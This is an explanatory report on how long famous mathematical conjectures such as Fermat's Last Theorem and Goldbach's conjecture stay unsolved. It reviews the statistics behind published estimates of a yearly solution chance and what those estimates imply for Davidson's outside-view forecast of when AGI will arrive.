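# How long famous mathematical conjectures stay unsolved, and what that says about when AGI will arrive

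## What are famous conjectures being used to measure?

A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that nobody has yet proved or disproved, usually proposed by someone who believes it is true. Some are solved within months, while others have stayed open for centuries. Mathematicians keep fairly good records of who proposed what and when, so researchers have used the dates to work out how long conjectures tend to stay open. They usually summarize the answer as the chance that mathematicians will solve an open conjecture in the coming year.

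People who try to forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive have no earlier AGI to learn from, so they look at how long other hard problems took to solve, including famous mathematical conjectures.

### Posing and settling a conjecture

Fermat's Last Theorem is probably the best-known example. Many sets of positive whole numbers satisfy a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Around 1637, Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that none satisfy the same equation with cubes, fourth powers or any higher power, and that he had a proof too long for the margin. Nobody found his proof. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, some 358 years later. An article in Physics World uses the case to show that answering a simple question can require mathematicians to invent new tools first.

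The four-colour theorem began in 1852, when Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours seemed to be enough to fill in any flat map so that no two regions with a common border matched. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to a long but finite list of cases and having a computer check them.

Goldbach's conjecture, which is still open, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes (for example, 10 is 3 + 7). It goes back to a letter that Christian Goldbach sent to Leonhard Euler in June 1742. Euler replied that he was certain it was true but could not prove it. Computers have since confirmed it for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, which is encouraging but not a proof, because a larger even number could still be an exception.

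A conjecture is resolved, and its time as an open problem ends, when someone proves it, disproves it, or proves that the usual axioms cannot decide it. A single counterexample is enough to disprove a statement about all numbers or all shapes. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a model developed by OpenAI found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős proposed in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The continuum hypothesis is an example of a conjecture the usual axioms cannot decide. Georg Cantor claimed in 1878 that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of all real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed that the standard axioms of set theory cannot disprove this claim, and in 1963 Paul Cohen showed that they cannot prove it either.

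The time to resolution is the number of years from when a conjecture is posed to when it is settled. Both dates are much clearer than they are for most human projects, such as learning to fly, but they can still be a little uncertain. Goldbach counted 1 as a prime, which mathematicians no longer do, and the version of his conjecture now quoted comes from Euler's reply. Fermat's marginal note was not published until 1670, after his death, so counting from publication could take 33 years off the total. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem that mathematicians accepted for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found the error in it.

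Computers have added a new uncertainty about when a conjecture counts as solved. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic who was working with its internal Claude models, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement that governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof was formally verified, meaning that software had checked every step. The Clay Mathematics Institute, in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), called this a moment of enormous historic significance. But the institute is not rushing to award the $1 million prize it has offered for the problem since 2000. It expects the work of reaching a rigorous human understanding to be arduous, and the principles behind its rules concern broad acceptance as well as correctness. A table of conjectures would list the hypothesis as solved in 2026, after 167 years, because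 it had been proved by then. Someone who wants to record when mathematicians understood the answer would have to wait. In a data set where lifetimes run to decades or centuries, a gap of a few years at either end matters little.

### Why forecasters of AGI look at conjectures

AGI has no agreed definition. The relevant one here comes from Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a study for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. It defines AGI as a computer program, or a collection of programs, that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. A system that matched every human expert but cost a thousand times as much would not qualify.

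Davidson forecasts the arrival of AGI by taking what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls an outside view, which starts from how similar undertakings have gone and ignores the plan for the one at hand. He deliberately leaves out which abilities AI systems still lack, how hard each will be, and how many years they will take in total. Instead, he asks the reader to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which most people consider the start of the field of AI. Once a year this person hears how many researchers are working on AI, how much computing power they have, and that AGI does not exist yet. Davidson then asks what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by some later date.

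To answer that from the annual news, the hermit needs a starting estimate, from before the work began, of how hard this sort of thing is. Sixty-odd years of failure should badly discourage someone who had expected success within a decade but hardly trouble someone who had expected it to take a thousand years.

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to supply a starting estimate. A family planning a new kitchen does this when it asks the neighbours how long theirs took. Choosing a class for AGI is harder because AGI can be described as a hard problem in computer science, the declared goal of a scientific field, or an invention that would transform work, and each description suggests different past cases. Davidson therefore draws a rough estimate from each of several classes and gives more weight to those that seem more relevant. Notable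 conjectures are one of his four classes, and they give a yearly chance of about 1 in 170. He rates this class as having the best data of the four but being the least informative.

Conjectures provide better data than technologies do. A conjecture's wording stays fixed while people work on it, whereas engineers often change a project's goals to suit what they have managed to achieve. There are also many famous conjectures, while inventions on the scale of AGI are so rare that Davidson thinks there may be no true example. And a conjecture that has gone unsolved for two centuries can still be listed as an open problem, but histories may leave out a technology that never worked.

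### From dates to a yearly chance

The natural first graph to draw from the dates of a hundred conjectures is a survival curve, which shows the fraction still open t years after they were posed. (The term comes from medicine, where the curve follows patients.) Each conjecture's age is counted from the year it was posed, so one from 1742 and one from 1946 can sit on the same curve. The curve starts at 100% and never rises. If 71 of the hundred are still open at age 50, the curve is at 71% there.

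The yearly chance of solution is the probability that a conjecture still open at the start of a year is solved during that year. Statisticians call this the hazard rate. Because it applies only to conjectures that are still open, a constant yearly chance produces fewer solutions each year. If the chance were 10%, ten of the hundred conjectures would be solved in the first year, but only nine in the second, because only ninety would be left.

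When the chance really does stay the same from year to year, a short formula connects it to the survival curve. Call the yearly chance p. A conjecture gets through one year unsolved with probability 1 − p, through two years with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and so on. The fraction still open after t years is therefore

S(t) = (1 − p)^t

The half-life is the time after which half the conjectures have been resolved. To find it, set S(t) to one half and solve for t, which gives

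half-life = ln 2 / −ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. Turned round to give the yearly chance from a half-life of h years, the formula becomes p = 1 − 2^(−1/h).

If the half-life is 100 years, then p = 1 − 2^(−0.01), which is about 0.7% a year, or roughly 1 in 145. When p is this small, it is approximately 0.69 divided by the half-life.

| Half-life | Yearly chance of solution | Still open after 10 years | Still open after 100 years | Still open after 300 years |
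|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1.4% (1 in 73) | 87% | 25% | 2% |
| 100 years | 0.7% (1 in 145) | 93% | 50% | 13% |
| 200 years | 0.35% (1 in 289) | 97% | 71% | 35% |

If conjectures have a 1 in 145 chance of being solved each year, their half-life is 100 years, meaning half would be solved within a century. The average wait is longer, at 145 years, because a minority stay open for a very long time. By year 145, only about 37% would still be open. Adding up the yearly chances overstates the chance of a solution, slightly over ten years (6.9% instead of 6.7%) but substantially over a century (69% instead of 50%).

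The same arithmetic makes the famous cases look less unusual. With a half-life of 100 years, we should expect about 40 of every hundred conjectures to outlast the 124 years of the four-colour problem, and about eight to last as long as Fermat's Last Theorem did, without any special explanation.

Davidson's figure comes from a study that Asya Bergal wrote up for the research group AI Impacts in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020). Its headline result is also a half-life of about 100 years. The curve that fitted the data best had a half-life of 117 years, which converts to 0.59% a year, or 1 in 170. So people cite both "about 100 years" and "1 in 170" as the study's result, although a half-life of exactly 100 years would give 1 in 145.

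All of these conversions assume that p is constant. Under that assumption, a conjecture's age doesn't affect its chance of being solved, so Goldbach's conjecture, which is 284 years old, is as likely to be solved next year as one posed last week. If p changes over time, the survival curve still shows the age by which half the conjectures were solved, but no single yearly probability describes the whole curve.

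### What a forecaster has to check

Anyone who wants to use a figure like 1 in 170 for AGI first needs to know whether it is right for conjectures. The records cover only the problems that somebody thought worth writing down, which may be harder or easier than the rest. They also span centuries in which the number of mathematicians changed enormously. The solvers have recently changed too, and *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes dozens of open problems solved within a few months by AI systems or by people who relied heavily on them. More data and better statistics can help with all of these difficulties.

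More data on conjectures will not show whether the figure applies to AGI. One could know the yearly chance for conjectures precisely and still learn nothing about AGI, if building a machine that does people's work is a different kind of task from proving a theorem. Bergal claims only that the times may help form a starting estimate for AI problems, to the extent that open theoretical problems in AI are like problems in mathematics. That claim covers only theoretical problems, whereas Davidson's AGI is a working system that has to match people on cost.

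## How long have famous conjectures stayed open?

At least three groups have collected the dates of famous conjectures to find out how quickly mathematicians solve them. Two of the groups put the yearly chance that an open conjecture is solved at about 1% and 0.6%. Most of the statistical difficulty comes from conjectures that are still open, because nobody knows how long they will take to solve.

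### Eighteen solved problems

In December 2010 the scientist Samuel Arbesman and the journalist Rachel Courtland published a forecast in New Scientist for P versus NP, a problem in computer science with a $1 million prize. It asks whether a computer that can quickly check the solution to a puzzle can always find one quickly too. They put the chance of an answer by 2024 at roughly 50%. (Nobody has found one yet.)

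*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) describes Arbesman and Courtland's method for estimating the chance that P versus NP will be solved by a given year. Arbesman and Courtland worked out how many years each of 18 solved mathematical problems had taken, then drew a cumulative curve showing the fraction solved within 10 years, 50 years and so on. The estimate for a given year is the fraction solved by the age P versus NP will reach that year. Stephen Cook stated the problem precisely in 1971, so it turned 53 in 2024. If Arbesman and Courtland counted from 1971, about half of their 18 problems must have taken 53 years or less.

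That starting date is debatable. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (Lipton and Regan, 2019) traces the question to a 1956 letter from Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann, which would have made it 68 years old in 2024.

Reading a forecast straight off the curve also ignores the fact that, by 2010, P versus NP had already been open for 39 years. Those of the 18 problems that were solved in less than 39 years are no guide to one that has been open longer. If the yearly chance of a solution is constant and a new problem has a 50% chance of being solved within 53 years, then a problem that has already been open for 39 years has only a 17% chance of being solved in the next 14. On that assumption, the 50% forecast was about three times too high, if it did come directly from the curve.

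A reader on New Scientist's website raised a different objection, which was that the method looked only at problems somebody had solved.

### Conjectures that nobody has solved yet

If a conjecture is still open when researchers collect their data, they know only a minimum for how long it will take to resolve. Statisticians call this a censored case. In 2020, for example, Goldbach's conjecture had been open for 278 years, and it could take 279 or 1,000 years in total to resolve.

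Censored cases, the conjectures that are still open, are easy to leave out because they have no final solution time to enter. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) has a table of conjectures that mathematicians have proved since 1960. The first four had taken 60, 78, 8 and 24 years, an average of 42.5. The table can't be used to work out how often conjectures are proved, because it includes only proved ones. It also favours quick solutions, since a conjecture from 1963 could appear in a 2024 table only if somebody proved it within 61 years.

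Seven famous conjectures are enough to show how much this matters, three of which this report has not yet described. Kepler's conjecture is that no way of stacking equal balls fills more of the space than the pyramid greengrocers use for oranges. Poincaré's is, roughly, that a finite three-dimensional space without edges must be a stretched or squashed sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Catalan's is that 8 and 9 (2³ and 3²) are the only consecutive positive whole numbers that are both powers of smaller ones.

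| Conjecture | Posed | Settled | Years open by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | 1904 | 2003 | 99 |
| Four-colour theorem | 1852 | 1976 | 124 |
| Catalan's conjecture | 1844 | 2002 | 158 |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | Open in 2020 | 161 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 1742 | Open in 2020 | 278 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 1637 | 1995 | 358 |
| Kepler conjecture | 1611 | 1998 | 387 |

The seven conjectures had been open for a combined 1,565 years, and mathematicians resolved five of them in that time. That is a rate of 0.32% a year, or 1 in 313, which gives a half-life of about 217 years.

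This division is the standard estimate when the yearly chance p is constant, and a few lines of algebra show why. To fall in its t-th year, a conjecture has to get through t − 1 years unsolved and then meet its solver, which has probability (1 − p)^(t−1) × p. The probability of still being open after t years is (1 − p)^t. If there are d resolutions and T open years in total, multiplying the probabilities for all the conjectures gives

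L(p) = p^d × (1 − p)^(T−d)

L(p) is largest when p = d/T, so d/T is the yearly chance that makes the observed record most likely. Goldbach's conjecture, still unsolved after 278 years, adds 278 to T and nothing to d.

Leaving out the two open conjectures gives a rate of 5 divided by 1,126, or 0.44% a year, and a half-life of 156 years. Counting both as solved in 2020 gives almost the same half-life, 155 years. Either mistake makes mathematicians look about 40% faster than they were.

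The 217-year half-life is too unreliable to quote as a finding, because it rests on only five resolutions among seven hand-picked conjectures, all famous and at least 99 years old. Even if the yearly chance of resolution were constant and the seven were a fair sample, the usual 95% confidence interval for the half-life would run from about 93 to 670 years. The estimate is also sensitive to a single proof. Including the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives six resolutions in 1,577 open years, which lowers the half-life by 35 years to 182.

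### Hisano and Sornette's 144 conjectures

Hisano and Sornette set out to redo the New Scientist forecast with more data and with open problems included. They started from Wikipedia's "List of conjectures", which had about 160 entries, and searched for the original source of each one. They could not date 16 of them, which left 144. By January 2012, mathematicians had proved or disproved 60 of these, and 84 were still open.

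They drew one survival curve for how long the solved conjectures had stayed open and another for the ages of the ones still open. If the yearly chance of a conjecture being solved is constant, the two curves should have the same shape, so comparing them tests that assumption.

The curves are hard to read directly because people have posed conjectures at an increasing rate. The number on the list grew by about 2% a year, which triples it every 55 years. Most entries are therefore too recent to have stayed open for 200 years, which makes long waits look rarer than they are. Hisano and Sornette also suspected that Wikipedia was missing many conjectures that took a few years to a few decades to solve. To reduce this problem, they dropped all times shorter than 20 years. The two curves then nearly coincided, except at the four longest times.

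They estimated the rate by simulating histories of mathematics. The program picked random dates for new conjectures, with about 2% more of them each year, and drew each one's time to proof from a chosen formula. Any conjecture whose proof fell after 2012 counted as open. They adjusted the formula until the simulated lists resembled the real one, including its ratio of 42 solved conjectures to 80 open ones. (The full list had 60 solved and 84 open, so the 20-year cut seems to have removed 18 solved conjectures and four open ones.) The best-fitting constant rate was 0.01 a year, which gives an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69 years.

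There is a quick way to see where 0.01 comes from. If the number of new conjectures grows at a rate g, and each open conjecture has a yearly chance λ of falling, then the share of all conjectures that are open eventually settles at

open share = g / (g + λ)

With g = 0.02 and λ = 0.01, two-thirds of the conjectures should be open. After the cut, 80 out of 122 were, or 66%. On the full list, 84 out of 144 were open, or 58%, and the same formula gives a yearly chance of 1.4% and a half-life of only 49 years. If the chance were constant, dropping the short times would not have changed the open share. So, based on this list, 1% is a reasonable estimate for conjectures that have already lasted 20 years, but it is probably too low for new ones.

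They tried four formulas, including a constant rate, and all four matched the data about equally well. Another was the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. With the values they fitted, the constant rate and the lognormal compare as follows.

| Age of conjecture | Still open with a constant rate of 0.01 | Still open with the lognormal fit |
|---|---|---|
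| 10 years | 90% | 94% |
| 100 years | 37% | 37% |
| 300 years | 5% | 11% |
| 500 years | 0.7% | 5% |

The formulas agree at 100 years but differ by a factor of seven at 500. Hisano and Sornette concluded that they had too few conjectures to tell which formula was better, so they chose the simplest one, a constant rate.

Even their preferred model fits about half a dozen solved conjectures very poorly. Lipton and Regan name Fermat's Last Theorem and the honeycomb conjecture as two of them. The honeycomb conjecture is that regular hexagons divide a flat surface into cells of equal area with the least total perimeter. It dates from 36 BCE or earlier, and Thomas Hales proved it in 1999. If a conjecture had a 1% chance of being solved each year, its chance of lasting that long would be about 1 in 700 million, so a list of 144 should not contain one. More likely, hardly anyone was trying to prove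 it for most of those two thousand years.

The study's conclusions are largely negative, and people who cite it for a rate of 1% a year should say so. Hisano and Sornette judged that they had too little data for a meaningful conclusion and that mathematics had changed too much over the period, particularly in the number of people doing it. They wrote that they "cannot really reject" a constant rate of 0.01, which is a much weaker claim than having measured that rate. They published a version in The Mathematical Intelligencer under the more cautious title *Challenges to the Assessment of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures* (2013).

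They nevertheless offered a best guess for P versus NP, a 41% chance of a solution by 2024, and called the earlier 50% rather optimistic but of the right order of magnitude. They describe their calculation as allowing for growth in the number of mathematicians. But 41% is also what a constant rate of 0.01 gives, with no growth at all, over the 53 years from 1971 to 2024:

1 − e^(−0.01 × 53) = 0.41

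Counting from Gödel's letter in 1956 instead gives 49%, so the choice of starting date could explain nearly all of the disagreement with New Scientist. If the 41% forecast was calculated from the date the problem was posed, that was a mistake, because in January 2012 only 12 years remained before 2024. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of a solution in that time was 11%.

Lipton and Regan compare forecasts of this kind with a rule that needs no data on other conjectures. If you come across something at a random moment in its life, and it has already lasted t years, there is a 50% chance that it will last between t/3 and 3t more years. P versus NP was 63 years old in 2019, counting from 1956, so the rule gives even odds of a solution between 2040 and 2208. The rule's weak point is its assumption that the moment is random. Lipton heard about the problem within months of Cook's 1971 paper,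 and someone applying the rule then would have been almost certain of a solution within a few decades.

### How AI Impacts built its curve

The AI Impacts study also began with Wikipedia. The group collected conjectures in 2014, recorded when they were proposed and resolved, and in 2020 noted any changes in status. Bergal published the results that April and last revised them in March 2021. The write-up does not give the number of conjectures or resolutions, though it links to a spreadsheet containing the list. The precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of resolutions. The 95% range in the small example, which had five, covered a factor of seven, whereas with 60 it would extend about a quarter either way.

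To include the open conjectures, AI Impacts used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. It works by moving along the ages at which something happened. At each age when a conjecture fell, the researcher counts how many conjectures on the list were still open just before that age, works out the fraction that got past it, and multiplies the curve by that fraction. As a formula,

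S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over every resolution age up to t

where nᵢ is the number still open and under observation just before that age, and dᵢ is the number resolved at it.

Here are the steps for the seven conjectures, again with the data as of 2020.

| Age | Event | Open just before | Fraction that got past | Curve afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Proof of Poincaré | 7 | 6/7 | 86% |
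| 124 | Proof of four-colour | 6 | 5/6 | 71% |
| 158 | Proof of Catalan | 5 | 4/5 | 57% |
| 161 | Riemann record ends | 4 | No change | 57% |
| 278 | Goldbach record ends | 3 | No change | 57% |
| 358 | Proof of Fermat | 2 | 1/2 | 29% |
| 387 | Proof of Kepler | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The Riemann hypothesis was still unsolved at ages 99, 124 and 158, so it counts as open at all three. Its record ends at age 161 with no solution, so it then leaves the calculation without lowering the curve. The method assumes that after that age it would have had the same chance of being solved as the conjectures that remain.

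Including the open conjectures more than doubles the estimated age by which half are solved. The survival curve for the five solved conjectures alone drops below 50% at 158 years. The Kaplan–Meier curve, which also includes the open ones, does so at 358 years.

The curve in the example ends at zero because the conjecture with the longest record, Kepler's, was solved. No other conjecture is left at that length, so its proof multiplies the curve by zero. The AI Impacts curve also reaches zero, at 750 years, so the longest record on that list must belong to a solved conjecture too. The list therefore cannot include the honeycomb conjecture with a starting date of 36 BCE, which would give it a record of about 2,000 years.

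### Fitting a half-life to the curve

A Kaplan–Meier curve is a staircase, and no single half-life describes it exactly. To get one, AI Impacts fitted a smooth exponential curve to the steps. If the yearly chance is constant, then S(t) = (1 − p)^t, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln S(t) = t × ln(1 − p)

So the logarithm of the survival curve should fall in a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter half-life. AI Impacts fitted this line with the LOGEST function in Google Sheets, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the logged points, and got a half-life of 117 years.

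Bergal left out the last point because its value is zero, which has no logarithm, so LOGEST could not use it. She adds that the point still seems to fit the exponential reasonably well. It does on an ordinary graph, where a curve with a half-life of 117 years falls to about 1.2% by year 750, which is hard to tell from zero by eye. On a logarithmic scale, though, zero is infinitely far down, so no line could come near it.

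Fitting a line can give a different half-life from dividing resolutions by open years, even with the same data. In the seven-conjecture example, a line fitted to the four usable steps gives a half-life of 172 years, compared with 217 from the division. By default, LOGEST also fits the curve's starting height, which here would be 118%, an impossible value for a fraction of conjectures. Forcing the curve to start at 100% changes the half-life to 208 years.

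The far end of the curve has a lot of influence on the fitted line. The regression weights every point equally, whether a hundred conjectures are still open at that point or only two. When a hundred are open, one proof lowers the curve by 1%, but when two are left, one proof halves it. Points at the far end also have the most leverage on the slope. Without the step for Fermat's Last Theorem, the half-life in the example drops from 172 years to 101. If we kept that step and entered 1% instead of zero for Kepler's conjecture, because zero has no logarithm, the half-life would drop to 63 years.

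Dividing resolutions by open years avoids these problems and would be the better way to estimate a single yearly chance. A conjecture resolved after 750 years adds one resolution and 750 open years, and no step has to be left out. The staircase can still show whether a single yearly chance is a reasonable description. Bergal writes that the exponential fits closely, but she warns that the last part of the curve rests on few data points and could easily be inaccurate. The write-up gives no margin of error for the 117 years.

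### From 117 years to 1 in 170

Davidson credits his figure of 1 in 170 to AI Impacts, whose page gives only the half-life. Putting 117 years into the formula for a constant yearly chance gives

p = 1 − 2^(−1/117) = 0.005907

1 / p = 169.3

That is 1 in 170, rounded to two figures. The rounding hardly matters, given how much the half-life in the small example changed with the fitting method.

The AI Impacts study and the one by Hisano and Sornette give different estimates, although people summarize both as "about 100 years". That figure is an average wait in Hisano and Sornette's study but a half-life in the AI Impacts study. If conjectures are solved at a constant rate, the average wait is about 1.44 times the half-life.

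| | Hisano and Sornette | Bergal |
|---|---|---|
| Published result | Rate of 0.01 a year | Half-life of 117 years |
| Yearly chance | About 1 in 100 | About 1 in 170 |
| Half-life | 69 years | 117 years |
| Average wait | 100 years | 169 years |
| Solved within 50 years | 39% | 26% |

In the same units, the yearly chance from Hisano and Sornette is 1.7 times as high as the one Davidson used. The gap would be wider if Hisano and Sornette had included conjectures that took less than 20 years to solve. Some of the gap probably comes from the statistical methods, since Hisano and Sornette used a simulation to correct for the growing number of new conjectures, while AI Impacts fitted a line to a step-shaped graph. Some may come from the lists of conjectures, which the two groups compiled about two years apart. Both lists came from Wikipedia, so even close agreement between the figures would have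 been weak evidence that either holds for conjectures in general.

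## How does the choice of problems change the answer?

Both estimates use lists that Wikipedia's volunteers compiled knowing which conjectures had already been solved, so the estimated yearly chance of a solution depends on how the volunteers chose which conjectures to include. Bergal therefore claims the half-life only for conjectures that people remember as notable, and warns that several biases probably distort it.

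One way to avoid this is to take a list written at a known date, before anyone knew which problems would be solved, and count the solutions since. Such lists give yearly chances of a solution between about 0.4% and 2.4%. Davidson's 1 in 170 (0.59%) is near the bottom of that range.

### How memory distorts the estimate

Bergal's first worry is that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it. Open conjectures would then be undercounted, making the yearly chance of a solution look too high. Suppose mathematicians posed 100 conjectures a century ago and have solved 50 of them, which implies a 0.7% chance of solving each open conjecture in a given year. If a historian finds all 50 solved conjectures but only 25 of the open ones, the estimate rises to 1.1%.

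A list could also leave out solved conjectures, although Bergal does not mention this. Once someone proves a conjecture it becomes a theorem, often under a new name, and an editor listing conjectures could easily overlook it. A historian who found all 50 open conjectures but only 25 of the solved ones would get 0.4%. So the answer changes from 1 in 145 to 1 in 92 if half the open conjectures are forgotten, or to 1 in 247 if half the solved ones are.

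Very recent solutions are probably easier to remember too. Bergal points out that this matters only because mathematicians have not always posed conjectures at the same rate. If they had, the conjectures solved last year would be a normal mixture of old and new ones, and having too many of them on the list would do no harm. But the number of conjectures on Hisano and Sornette's list grew by about 2% a year. When the number of new conjectures grows at a rate g and the yearly chance is a constant λ, the conjectures that mathematicians solve in any one year have an average age of

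average age at solution = 1 / (g + λ)

Few of the conjectures open at any given time are old, because mathematicians posed fewer in the past and have already solved some of those. If the number posed each year grows by 2% (g = 0.02) and each open conjecture has a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year (λ = 1/170), the average age of open conjectures is 39 years, although a newly posed one waits 170 years on average. Solutions come from this pool of mostly young conjectures, so a list with too many recent solutions has too many short waits, which again makes the yearly chance look too high.

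Bergal's third bias has the opposite effect. A conjecture may become famous because it is especially hard, and Goldbach's would be far less famous if someone had proved it in 1743. Estimates based on famous conjectures would then understate how quickly conjectures in general are solved.

A further error, which Bergal does not spell out, arises when conjectures become famous because they are old. Suppose conjectures become famous only after 50 years, and mathematicians then solve 1% of the remaining ones each year. Famous conjectures would take 150 years to solve on average, and a researcher who divided the number of solutions by the total years open would report a yearly chance of 1 in 150 instead of 1 in 100. The first 50 years should not count, because a conjecture solved during them would never have made the list. The error is larger if the list includes conjectures that are still open,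 because each adds those 50 years to the total without adding a solution.

Conjectures that someone solves within a year or two are also likely to be missing, as Hisano and Sornette suspected of their own list. Hilbert's third problem could easily have been one of these. David Hilbert presented 23 problems to the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1900, and the third asks whether any flat-sided solid can be cut up and reassembled into any other of the same volume. According to the Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (2026), Hilbert's student Max Dehn found a counterexample that same year, before the written version of the lecture came out. People remember the question mainly because Hilbert listed it. Leaving out quick solutions like Dehn's makes the yearly chance of solving a conjecture look too low.

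An uncertain starting date, which is not on Bergal's list either, can also change the estimate. Counting from the earliest hint of a conjecture gives a lower yearly chance of a solution than counting from the first precise statement in print. The difference is often small. For example, *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (van Doorn, Judin and colleagues, 2026) reports a solution to a question about reordering products that S. Kohl asked on the website MathOverflow in 2013. The question appeared in a published collection a year later, so it took either 12 or 13 years to solve.

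A wrong finishing date can change a problem's recorded duration by decades. Josip Plemelj published a solution to Hilbert's 21st problem, on the existence of certain systems of differential equations, in 1908. Andrei Bolibrukh found a counterexample to Plemelj's result in 1990. Hilbert posed the problem in 1900, so it took 8 years if we use the first date and 90 if we use the second.

Some of these biases make the yearly chance look too high and others make it look too low. Nobody has measured how large they are, so there is no way to correct the Wikipedia figures directly.

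### Lists written before the solutions

A fixed list avoids most of these difficulties. Unsolved problems stay on it, however obscure they become, and a solution counts even if it arrives within months. Each problem's waiting time is measured from the day the list was published, so it doesn't include earlier years that the problem had to remain unsolved to be listed. If the chance of a solution is the same every year, the problem's age at publication doesn't matter.

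Exact solution dates are not essential either. The share of problems still open after t years should be (1 − p)^t, so the yearly chance is

p = 1 − (share still open)^(1/t)

The counts below come mainly from *How much has discovery accelerated?*, an August 2026 note by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain. METR wrote the note to see whether AI had sped up discovery, but for a historical rate it makes more sense to stop at the end of 2025, before AI systems began solving listed problems in large numbers.

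METR splits Hilbert's 23 problems into 28 rows, because some of them contain several questions. Twelve rows have dated solutions, the last from 1998, when Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture. Seven are open, and the other nine are disputed, partly solved or too vague to settle. If those nine count as open, 16 of the 28 rows were still open after 125 years:

p = 1 − (16/28)^(1/125) = 0.45%, or 1 in 224

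Without the nine unclear rows, 7 of the remaining 19 problems are open, and the yearly chance of a problem being solved is 0.80%, or 1 in 126. The figure Davidson used lies between the two estimates.

Classifying Hilbert's problems as resolved or unresolved takes judgement. The Simons Foundation lists seven of the 23 as resolved and only three as unresolved. It describes the rest as complicated, resolved for some cases or, for the fourth problem, too vague. It puts the first problem, the continuum hypothesis, under "It's complicated", though many mathematicians would say that Cohen's 1963 result settled it. The 23rd is only a call to develop the calculus of variations further, which has no natural end point.

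The foundation also gives dates, so we can divide the number of solutions by the total years the problems were open. Its seven resolved problems have nine separately dated answers, which took a combined 416 years, counting from 1900. The three unresolved problems add 375 years by 2025. Nine solutions in 791 years is a 1.1% chance per year, or 1 in 88. Counting the other 13 problems as open adds 1,625 years and lowers the chance to 1 in 268. The same list can therefore give answers that differ by a factor of three, almost entirely because of what counts as solved.

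The other lists are more recent. In 1998 the mathematician Stephen Smale proposed 18 problems for the next century. METR counts five as solved, four by the end of 2025 and one with AI help in 2026. No single proof could settle Smale's last problem, which concerns the limits of human and artificial intelligence. The Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium problems date from 2000, and by 2025 only the Poincaré conjecture had a proof.

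The Open Problems Project is a list of 78 questions in computational geometry, which studies algorithms for shapes. Its contributors have recorded 17 solutions, 13 of them by 2010 and one each in 2015, 2019, 2023 and 2024. METR could not find the dates on which questions were added, so the early solutions can't be used to calculate a solution rate. The later ones allow a rough estimate if all 78 questions were on the list by 2010. In that case, 65 were still open then, and mathematicians solved four of them in the next 15 years. If some questions were added later, the true rate was higher.

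The last of METR's lists is by Ben Green, who has circulated 100 open problems since 2018, mostly about whole numbers and how sets of them combine. METR records the list as 101 rows and dates 13 solutions to between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year.

The final column of the table shows how many solutions each list should have produced if the yearly chance were really 1 in 170.

| List | Open at the start | Years | Solved by the end of 2025 | Yearly chance | Expected at 1 in 170 |
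|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert, unclear rows counted as open | 28 | 125 | 12 | 0.45% (1 in 224) | 14.6 |
| Hilbert, unclear rows left out | 19 | 125 | 12 | 0.80% (1 in 126) | 9.9 |
| Smale | 18 | 27 | 4 | 0.93% (1 in 108) | 2.7 |
| Millennium problems | 7 | 25 | 1 | 0.61% (1 in 163) | 1.0 |
| Open Problems Project, after 2010 | 65 | 15 | 4 | 0.42% (1 in 237) | 5.5 |
| Green | 101 | 7 | 13 | 1.95% (1 in 51) | 4.1 |

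Every list except Green's is compatible with a yearly chance of 1 in 170, but most of the lists are short, so this is weaker support than it looks. The Millennium problems match the figure almost exactly, yet one solution in 153 open years would be unsurprising if the yearly chance were anywhere between about 1 in 27 and 1 in 6,000. The lists also overlap. The Poincaré conjecture is on both the Millennium list and Smale's, so Grigori Perelman's proof counts twice. The Riemann hypothesis is on those two lists and Hilbert's.

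Green's list is a real exception. If each problem had a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year, we would expect about four solutions in seven years, and the probability of 13 or more would be less than one in a thousand. Green also revises the list, so if some of the 101 problems were added after 2019, they have had less than seven years to be solved and the true rate is even higher.

### Sixty years of group theory

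The Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory (the branch of algebra that studies symmetry), is a much larger test. Soviet mathematicians began it in 1965 at a meeting in the village of Kourovka. A new issue has come out every two to four years since, and the 21st appeared in 2026. Its editors, Khukhro and Mazurov, reported in *Unsolved Problems in Group Theory The Kourovka Notebook* (2014) that mathematicians had solved more than three-quarters of the problems from the first two issues.

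The problem numbers allow a slightly more exact count. The first issue's numbering goes up to at least 87, and 20 of those problems are still on the open list. If mathematicians solved the other 67, the calculation for the 60 years to 2025 is

p = 1 − (20/87)^(1/60) = 2.4%, or 1 in 41

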